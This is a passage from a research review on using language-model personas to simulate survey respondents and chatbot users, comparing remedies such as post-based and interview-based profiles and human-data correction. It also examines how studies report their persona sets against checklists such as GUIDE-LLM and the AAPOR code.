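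In another test, personas reacted to two imaginary products, a meal-delivery app and an assistant for people moving to London. They raised problems such as a lack of space in a shared fridge and rent deposits due before the first salary. Personas from the evolved program raised 77% of the problems found by any method for one product and 79% for the other, compared with 74% for both products with the simpler program. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by asking a good model to write a varied generator, without running the search, which took three days and about 25 million calls to Gemma.

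A persona set that over-represents rare kinds of users is useful for finding failures but misleading about how common they are. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are very hostile, and it fails half of them but only 1% of everyone else. Its real failure rate is about 2%. If 20% of the personas are hostile, the measured rate will be 10.8%. Giving each hostile persona a weight of 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 and each of the others a weight of 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225 recovers the correct rate, but the developer can only calculate these weights if they know what share of real users are hostile.

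### Profiles from social media posts

*Synthia* bases each persona on one real person's Bluesky posts. It starts with about 170 million English-language posts by 650,000 users, samples about 3,000 of those users, and has Gemma 3 27B write a life story for each. It then matches each respondent from two Pew surveys with the persona whose apparent demographics are closest to the respondent's.

*Synthia* mainly compares its personas with Anthology, a set of life stories that a model invented without any source. On one survey, both sets had a Wasserstein distance of about 0.35 from the human answers. On the other, the distance was 0.38 for *Synthia* and 0.43 for Anthology. The human baselines were 0.06 and 0.08, so most of the gap remained. The personas' answers to related questions were also much less consistent with one another than people's answers were.

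Differences in accuracy between groups shrank in four of five demographic categories. The gap in distance between the best- and worst-simulated groups fell from 0.22 to 0.17 for gender and from 0.28 to 0.25 for income.

The posts also made the stories more coherent. About 18% contained a contradiction, compared with 63% for Anthology. (The paper prints these as 0.18% and 0.63%, which can't be right given its averages of 0.22 and 0.96 contradictions per persona.) But even when a story was based on more than 200 posts, about a quarter of its claims had no support in them.

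The approach is cheap because it uses existing posts and a model that runs on consumer hardware. But it leaves out anyone who isn't on Bluesky, as well as users with fewer than 100 posts in two years, which probably excludes most people who mainly read. Demographic matching can't fix this, because a 70-year-old persona matched to a 70-year-old respondent still comes from someone who posts regularly on Bluesky.

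The makers removed names and contact details, replaced account identifiers and blurred the timestamps. They relied on Bluesky's terms of service, which is a weaker protection than asking people for consent. The release includes who follows whom, and a pattern of connections can sometimes identify a person even when names are removed.

### Profiles from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to speak with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and repeated these tasks two weeks later.

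The 85% figure that Peng and colleagues cite comes from this study and is relative to how consistent participants' own answers were. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that simulations given only demographics reached about 70% on the same scale. In a later revision, Park and colleagues reran the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and reported how often the simulations' answers actually matched the participants'. Each simulation answered questions from the General Social Survey without seeing the person's own answers to them.

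| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the person's own | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
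| Bias towards maximizing earnings in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 80% of the time. Demographics alone added almost nothing to predictions of individuals, because giving everyone the most common answer would match 59% of the time. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency. It also closed about half of the gap on most measures of distortion, but eliminated none of the distortions.

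These results are much better than those of Peng and colleagues, whose digital twins gained almost nothing from 500 survey answers. The most likely reason is that the new questions were closer to the information in the profiles. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. In the economic games, where that kind of information was less useful, the extra detail didn't help. The better results could also come from the newer model.

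Accuracy became more equal across most groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points for political ideology and from 6.9 to 2.7 for education, but rose from 2.7 to 3.9 for religious attendance. Interviews without the survey answers also widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points, so interviews don't always make accuracy more equal.

Participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of tasks, about $63,000 in total. Shorter interviews might be enough. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy using interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the remaining fifth was drawn from the whole conversation, whereas a real 24-minute interview would have to skip topics.

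The sample had quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party, but some groups were still hard to recruit. Only 2.3% of participants (about 24 people) had no high-school degree, compared with a target of 10.6%, so each would need a weight of 4.6 to reach the target. Democrats and women were overrepresented, and every participant had to be willing to talk to an AI in English for two hours.

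Two-hour life stories are also much harder to share than census records. The interviews aren't public, and the participants agreed only to academic use. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), researchers must apply for access to the simulations, a log records each use, and participants can withdraw. These are sensible protections, but they make it hard to turn the set into a public benchmark. (Several of the researchers have since founded or taken stakes in companies that sell such simulations.)

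### Changing how the model answers

A researcher can also keep the profiles unchanged and ask the model for the probability of each answer. This method made Chen and colleagues' simulated totals much more accurate.

In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) modelled groups rather than individuals, training a model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. Given the national answers to a question, the model predicts how the answers of a group, such as young women, differ from them.

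Imam, who founded the company behind the model, compared it with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on the same task. Opus 5.5 did better on new questions, misplacing 3.3% of answers on average, compared with 4.7% for the specialized model. These low error rates are less impressive because the models already had the national result, and repeating that result for every group was off by only 5.6% on the full set of new questions.

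Researchers can also make the personas' answers more varied by using the probabilities to draw each answer at random. But drawing each answer separately loses any connection between answers that the profile doesn't explain. And a list of probabilities doesn't determine what a simulated user types next.

Using a model with less post-training might help too, given the evidence that post-training reduces variety. *Synthia* used base models to answer the surveys because earlier work had found them better at this than instruction-tuned models. It didn't repeat the comparison, and its remaining errors suggest that using a base model isn't enough.

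Training a model on the right data may work better than avoiding training. Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' profiles and their answers to the same questions. The trained model closed a median of 69% of the distortion gaps, compared with 54% for Opus 5.5 without such training. When they trained it on demographics alone, it closed only 28%. In the economic games, the trained models gave nearly everyone the same answer, so this kind of training can also cause collapse.

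### Correcting the result with real answers

Another remedy accepts that the simulated answers are biased and uses a small human sample to measure the bias. This is called prediction-powered inference. A model predicts the answers of a large group of N people, and the researcher asks a smaller random sample of n people from the same population. Then

estimate = average prediction for the N people + average of (real answer − prediction) for the n people

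Suppose the model predicts that 80% of 10,000 people would accept a chatbot policy. The researcher then asks 100 other people, and 65 say yes, where the model predicted 82. The model overestimated acceptance in this sample by 17 percentage points, so the researcher lowers the first figure by the same amount: 80 + (65 − 82) = 63%. This cancels the model's bias if the model overestimates acceptance by the same amount on average in both groups.

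*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to correct simulated survey averages using 100 human answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. The simulated averages were off by 35% to 86% before correction, depending on the simulation method, and by about 3% to 5% after the best correction.

However, 100 randomly chosen people already give an unbiased estimate by themselves. The simulation is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a simple approximation for how many people the combined data are worth when N is very large:

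effective sample size = n / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. The correlation for Peng and colleagues' digital twins was about 0.2, so R² would be about 0.04. Combining the predictions with answers from 100 people would then give about as precise an estimate as answers from 104 people without the predictions.

Even that small gain requires scaling the predictions properly. If the predictions vary as much as the real answers but correlate with them at only 0.2, the difference between the two has 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the variance of the real answers. Adding the simulation then makes the estimate from 100 people only as precise as one from about 62 people without it. Krsteski and colleagues therefore multiplied the predictions by a number λ between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. In this example, the best λ is 0.2,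 which reduces the variance to 0.96 times that of the real answers and makes the estimate as precise as one from about 104 people.

In their tests, the simulations reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average when λ was not tuned. With tuning, they increased it by 1% to 7%, so a hundred people plus hundreds or thousands of simulated answers gave about as much information as 101 to 107 people. These tests used small, older models, but Wei and Zhu also found average gains below 3% from language models across 83 questions about opinions and health. Ordinary statistical models trained on real answers produced gains of 7% to 12%.

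Language models may be more useful for new questions, where nobody has real answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted self-rated health about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 people.

The correction can't fix a biased human sample. If people without a high-school degree rarely answer the survey, the method will correct the model towards the people who do. It also corrects one estimate at a time and doesn't change the personas. A developer could use it to estimate what share of people prefer one chatbot to another, but the simulated conversations would be no more realistic.

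### Which remedies fix which steps?

| Remedy | Choosing the people | Writing the profiles | Answering | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (Hu and colleagues) | Improves the mix on measured traits | No change | Compensates for some errors | Little gain on other questionnaires |
| Evolved programs (Paglieri and colleagues) | Widens the range, but not in known proportions | More varied | More varied | 63% of the human personality range |
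| Posts (*Synthia*) | Matches survey demographics among available users | Based on real people, with some invention | Slightly closer to people | About five times the human baseline distance |
| Interviews (Park and colleagues) | Quotas, with some groups missing | Based on detailed accounts | More accurate and varied | About half of most distortions |
| Asking for probabilities | No change | No change | Better totals | Answers that don't fit together |
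| Base models | No change | No change | Possibly more varied | Too little direct testing |
| Human correction | Needs a good human sample | No change | Corrects the estimate, not the answers | Small gain over the human sample alone |

No study here shows that a remedy fixes both who is in a persona set and how the personas answer. Park and colleagues come closest, because they recruited a fairly balanced sample and made the answers more accurate and varied. But they compared the simulations with the same 1,052 people the simulations were based on, so groups missing from the sample couldn't lower the score.

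In a stronger test, researchers would interview a random sample of the population, weight the personas to correct for underrepresented groups, and ask the model for probabilities. They would then compare the results with a separate survey of people who hadn't taken part. The simulation would justify its cost only if it matched that survey more closely than the original participants' weighted answers did.

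## What should a study report about its personas?

A study should report whom its personas represent, where each part of their profiles came from, which models wrote and played them, and how their answers compare with real people's.

### What 63 studies reported

Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 persona studies. They searched for "persona" in the titles and abstracts of papers published between January 2023 and April 2025 at leading conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction, and kept full papers that tested at least one pretrained language model. Four of the researchers tried out a draft list of questions on the same few papers and revised it. Two people then coded each of the 63 papers and discussed any disagreements.

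They sorted the personas into five formats.

| Format | What the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "I am" | A first-person description, as if from the user | "I am a woman. I have 2 kids." |
| "You are" | A role to play | "You are a conservative person." |
| Preferences | Something the user likes | "I love to go to Disney World." |
| Real conversations | Chats that reveal the person's traits indirectly | Dialogues from Persona-Chat |
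| Survey responses | A table of traits or answers | "Age: 73", "Openness: Extremely High" |

A persona's format doesn't reliably show where its information came from. Most of the studies that used conversations relied on versions of Persona-Chat, whose characters are invented. In the survey format, the retired manager from PERSONA has a level of openness that was drawn at random, not taken from anyone's survey answer.

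Of the studies, 43% were aimed at a general population, 25% were about the users of a particular platform, such as a Reddit forum on journaling, and 11% were about simulated or fictional characters. The rest were about people in a certain place (8%), occupation (8%) or healthcare group (5%). Of all the studies, 35% discussed representativeness in their main text. A third reused an existing persona set unchanged, and 16% made only minor changes to one.

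In 60% of the studies, the interaction itself was artificial. For example, one prompt began "Suppose there is a person who is politically liberal", words that real users would rarely type.

Thirty papers named no demographic traits in their main text. Among the other 33, gender was the most common trait (25 papers), followed by age (19), race or ethnicity (17), political views (16), education (14) and religion (12). Seven papers mentioned non-binary people. Economic status, language and disability appeared in five papers each, sexual orientation in three and veteran status in one. It is unfortunate that so few papers reported economic status, because several studies have found that models simulate poorer people less accurately.

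These counts describe what researchers wrote about their personas. Batzner and colleagues didn't measure the persona sets themselves, partly because so many were incomplete or poorly documented. About 70% of the papers linked to a GitHub repository, but some repositories contained only a few sample profiles. A paper could discuss representativeness and still use a very skewed set. The counts would also miss a paper that used a good set but described it in an appendix.

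The 35% also includes studies that had little reason to discuss the subject. Without the seven studies about simulated or fictional characters, the figure would be at most 39% (22 of 56). The review left out preprints and workshop papers, and its keyword search probably missed work on "silicon samples" and "digital twins", much of which appears in social science journals. Survey researchers are used to describing their samples, so the missing studies may have reported more.

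### The checklist, with weak and adequate entries

Batzner and colleagues turned their questions into a six-part checklist. A team might, for example, have 400 personas ask a chatbot how to take their medicines, to see whether patients with less education understand the answers as well as other patients do. The team could fill in each part of the checklist badly or well.

| Part | Weak entry | Adequate entry |
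|---|---|---|
| **Application:** the task, the ability tested and the setting | We test personalization. | We test whether a pharmacy chatbot explains how to take a medicine in words the patient can follow. It doesn't diagnose or prescribe. |
| **Population:** the people represented, their traits and the persona format | Diverse users. | Irish adults who take at least one prescribed medicine. Each profile is a table with age, sex, education, first language and medicines. |
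| **Data source:** existing sets used, and how the team made the profiles | We used a popular persona set. | We drew 400 people at random from a 2025 health survey, using its weights. A language model added a paragraph about each person's daily routine. |
| **Ecological validity:** match to real users, evidence for the profiles, and realism of the interaction | The personas are realistic. | Each combination of age, sex and education is within 3 points of its share in the survey. The opening questions come from a pharmacy helpline, but the personas' later messages are longer than real ones. |
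| **Reproducibility:** code, data and documentation | The appendix has three sample profiles. | Our code and prompts are public. We can't publish the survey records, but anyone with access to the survey can rebuild the profiles. |
| **Generalizability:** baselines, comparisons between groups, funding, ethics, authors' backgrounds and limits | Future work could use more personas. | We compared education groups, and also tested the chatbot without the profiles. The chatbot's maker paid for the study. No author is a pharmacist. We excluded people who rely on a carer, for ethical reasons, so the results may not apply to them. |

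A study's description of its personas can be adequate even if it admits a fault, such as that the personas write overly long messages. Readers can then judge whether a chatbot that handles those messages would also handle a short one like "can i take these w food".

Reproducibility criteria are easiest to meet with invented personas. Batzner and colleagues recommend releasing the full persona set, but researchers often can't publish detailed profiles of real people, such as the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used. A study could therefore be rated less reproducible because it used better data.

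None of the 63 papers included a statement about how the authors' backgrounds might affect their work. Such a statement could help readers notice something the authors overlooked, but I would give it much less weight than a comparison with real patients.

### What the checklist leaves out

The imaginary team could complete every part of the checklist adequately and still get a misleading result. For example, 98% of the personas might say they understood the chatbot when only 75% of real patients would. The checklist covers the mix of people in the set but not how much their answers vary. It also has no separate entry for the model that writes the profiles or the model that answers as the personas, though Batzner and colleagues recommend disclosing which parts of a profile a language model wrote.

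The team could fix this with a few more entries:

- **Models.** Model A wrote the paragraphs about daily routines and Model B played the patients. We give the exact version, settings and dates for both.
- **Comparison with people.** We put the same questions to 200 real patients, and 75% of them said they understood, compared with 98% of the personas. Among those who left school early, the figures were 58% and 97%.
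- **Variation.** We report the spread of answers within each education group, for patients and for personas.
- **Other versions.** With Model C playing the same patients, 81% said they understood. We tried four prompts and report the results of all four.

The last entry matters because there are many ways to run a simulation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that researchers with no good basis for their choices could arrive at almost any result. A team that tries four prompts, three answering models and two temperature settings has 24 results to choose from. If its paper describes only one, readers can't tell whether that result was typical.

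A measure of variation isn't enough by itself either, because a model's answers can become more varied without better matching the people they are meant to represent. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on people's survey answers. The training raised the typical spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model became worse at predicting how a particular person's answer to a particular question would differ from the average, and the share of this variation it captured fell from 4.31% to 1.71%.

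Studies that claim to simulate individuals should report a baseline that gives everyone the average human answer to each question. This baseline was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

### Guidelines from other fields

In *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain how to choose measures for role-playing agents (RPAs), which are language models that play a person or character. They narrowed 1,676 papers from 2021 to 2024, including preprints, down to 122, then sorted the agents' traits into six kinds, the tasks into seven and the measures into seven. Under their guideline, a researcher first picks measures that suit the agent's traits, then ones that suit the task. For personas with demographic traits, the guideline recommends psychological measures, checks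 of internal consistency and comparisons with real behaviour or other outside evidence.

This would have helped the pharmacy team by prompting them to compare the personas with people. But the recommendations are mostly the three kinds of measure that earlier papers used most often, which doesn't necessarily make them good measures. For agents defined by their beliefs and values, the recommended agent measures don't include comparison with outside evidence, although it seems just as necessary there.

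Chen, Yao and colleagues illustrate the guideline with one well-known study that fits it and one conference submission that doesn't fit it and whose reviewers complained about missing results. The two chosen examples show how to use the guideline, but they are weak evidence that it improves research. The team doesn't present it as a strict standard.

Behavioural scientists have a more detailed standard for reporting models, the 14-item *GUIDE-LLM* checklist. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues describe it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. A panel of experts chose the items, and 80 of them voted in the final round, where an item needed more than two thirds of the votes. The checklist includes the exact version of each model, the date of access, the settings, the prompts and whether people checked the output. Researchers who use several models have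 to state what each one did, so a persona study would report both the model that writes the personas and the model that answers. Researchers should also describe how they changed their prompts.

However, *GUIDE-LLM* has no item for the target population. The items on comparing several models and checking for bias both missed the two-thirds threshold and became optional, although they are among the most useful checks for a persona set.

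In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended their code of ethics, which now has rules for synthetic respondents. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), AI-generated respondents don't count as participants, and researchers shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They have to describe how they generated the responses, what the AI did, and whether and how people validated it, or state that they don't know. Alignment researchers mostly aren't pollsters, but they could easily adopt this wording to avoid misleading descriptions, such as writing "We surveyed 1,000 Americans" when they ran 1,000 prompts.

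The code draws on *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by an AAPOR task force. The report separates required disclosures from "enhanced" ones, which the task force strongly encourages. The model's name, version and settings are only in the enhanced group, partly because researchers who use a commercial platform may not know them. The report's sample statement for a study with 500 synthetic responses includes the product's name, a note that researchers reviewed the output, and a link to earlier validation work, but no figure for how closely the responses matched people's.

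The sample statement from Rothschild and colleagues rightly gives no margin of error. They even advise against reporting the number of AI "instances", because the instances aren't independent of one another. For the same reason, a large persona set can provide only as much information as a few independent people. I would still report the number of personas, as the sample statement does, as long as nobody treats it as a sample size.

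The table compares the four, counting the AAPOR code and task force report as one.

| What to report | Batzner and colleagues | Chen, Yao and colleagues | *GUIDE-LLM* | AAPOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Source of the profiles | Yes | No | Only through prompts and code | As part of how the responses were made |
| Each model's role and version | Only through general documentation | No | Yes | Role required, version encouraged |
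| Comparison with people or other outside evidence | For the mix of people, not their answers | For four of six kinds of trait | Human checks of the output, of any kind | Whether and how people validated the output |
| Variation in answers | No | Sometimes, for the variety of text | No | No |

A researcher could cover most of this by using Batzner and colleagues' checklist to describe the people and *GUIDE-LLM* to describe the models, but would still have to report how much the answers vary.

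### Has reporting improved?

There is little sign of general improvement so far, but the evidence is thin. Nobody seems to have repeated Batzner and colleagues' review for papers published after April 2025. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) says the lack of checks persists, but it cites that same review, so it isn't independent evidence. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that no earlier study combined all the features it looked for, such as repeated surveys of the same people and checks on subgroups. This is unsurprising, because those were the features of its own design.

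Of the 52 papers in Ahn and colleagues' review that applied simulated answers, 35 checked only whether the averages matched people's, 11 also checked the distribution, and six compared the simulation with each person's answers to several questions. None of those six reported the simple baseline. The review mixes older and newer papers, so it shows that weak checks are common but not whether they are becoming less common.

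Some researchers have started to use the new standards. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, from November 2026, includes an entry for each of the 14 items on the *GUIDE-LLM* checklist. It lists model versions and access dates, and warns that companies may change the models without renaming them. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also includes the checklist. Two papers are only a small sign of uptake, and the checklist did not require either of them to name a target population.

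Conferences could speed this up by changing their checklists. According to a comparison in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), the checklist for AAAI, one of the conferences in the 2025 review, has no item for a model's name and version. The ACL and NeurIPS checklists cover it only in part. Neither these three checklists nor *GUIDE-LLM* has an item for what happens to a study's results when a company retires the model and nobody can run the same personas again.
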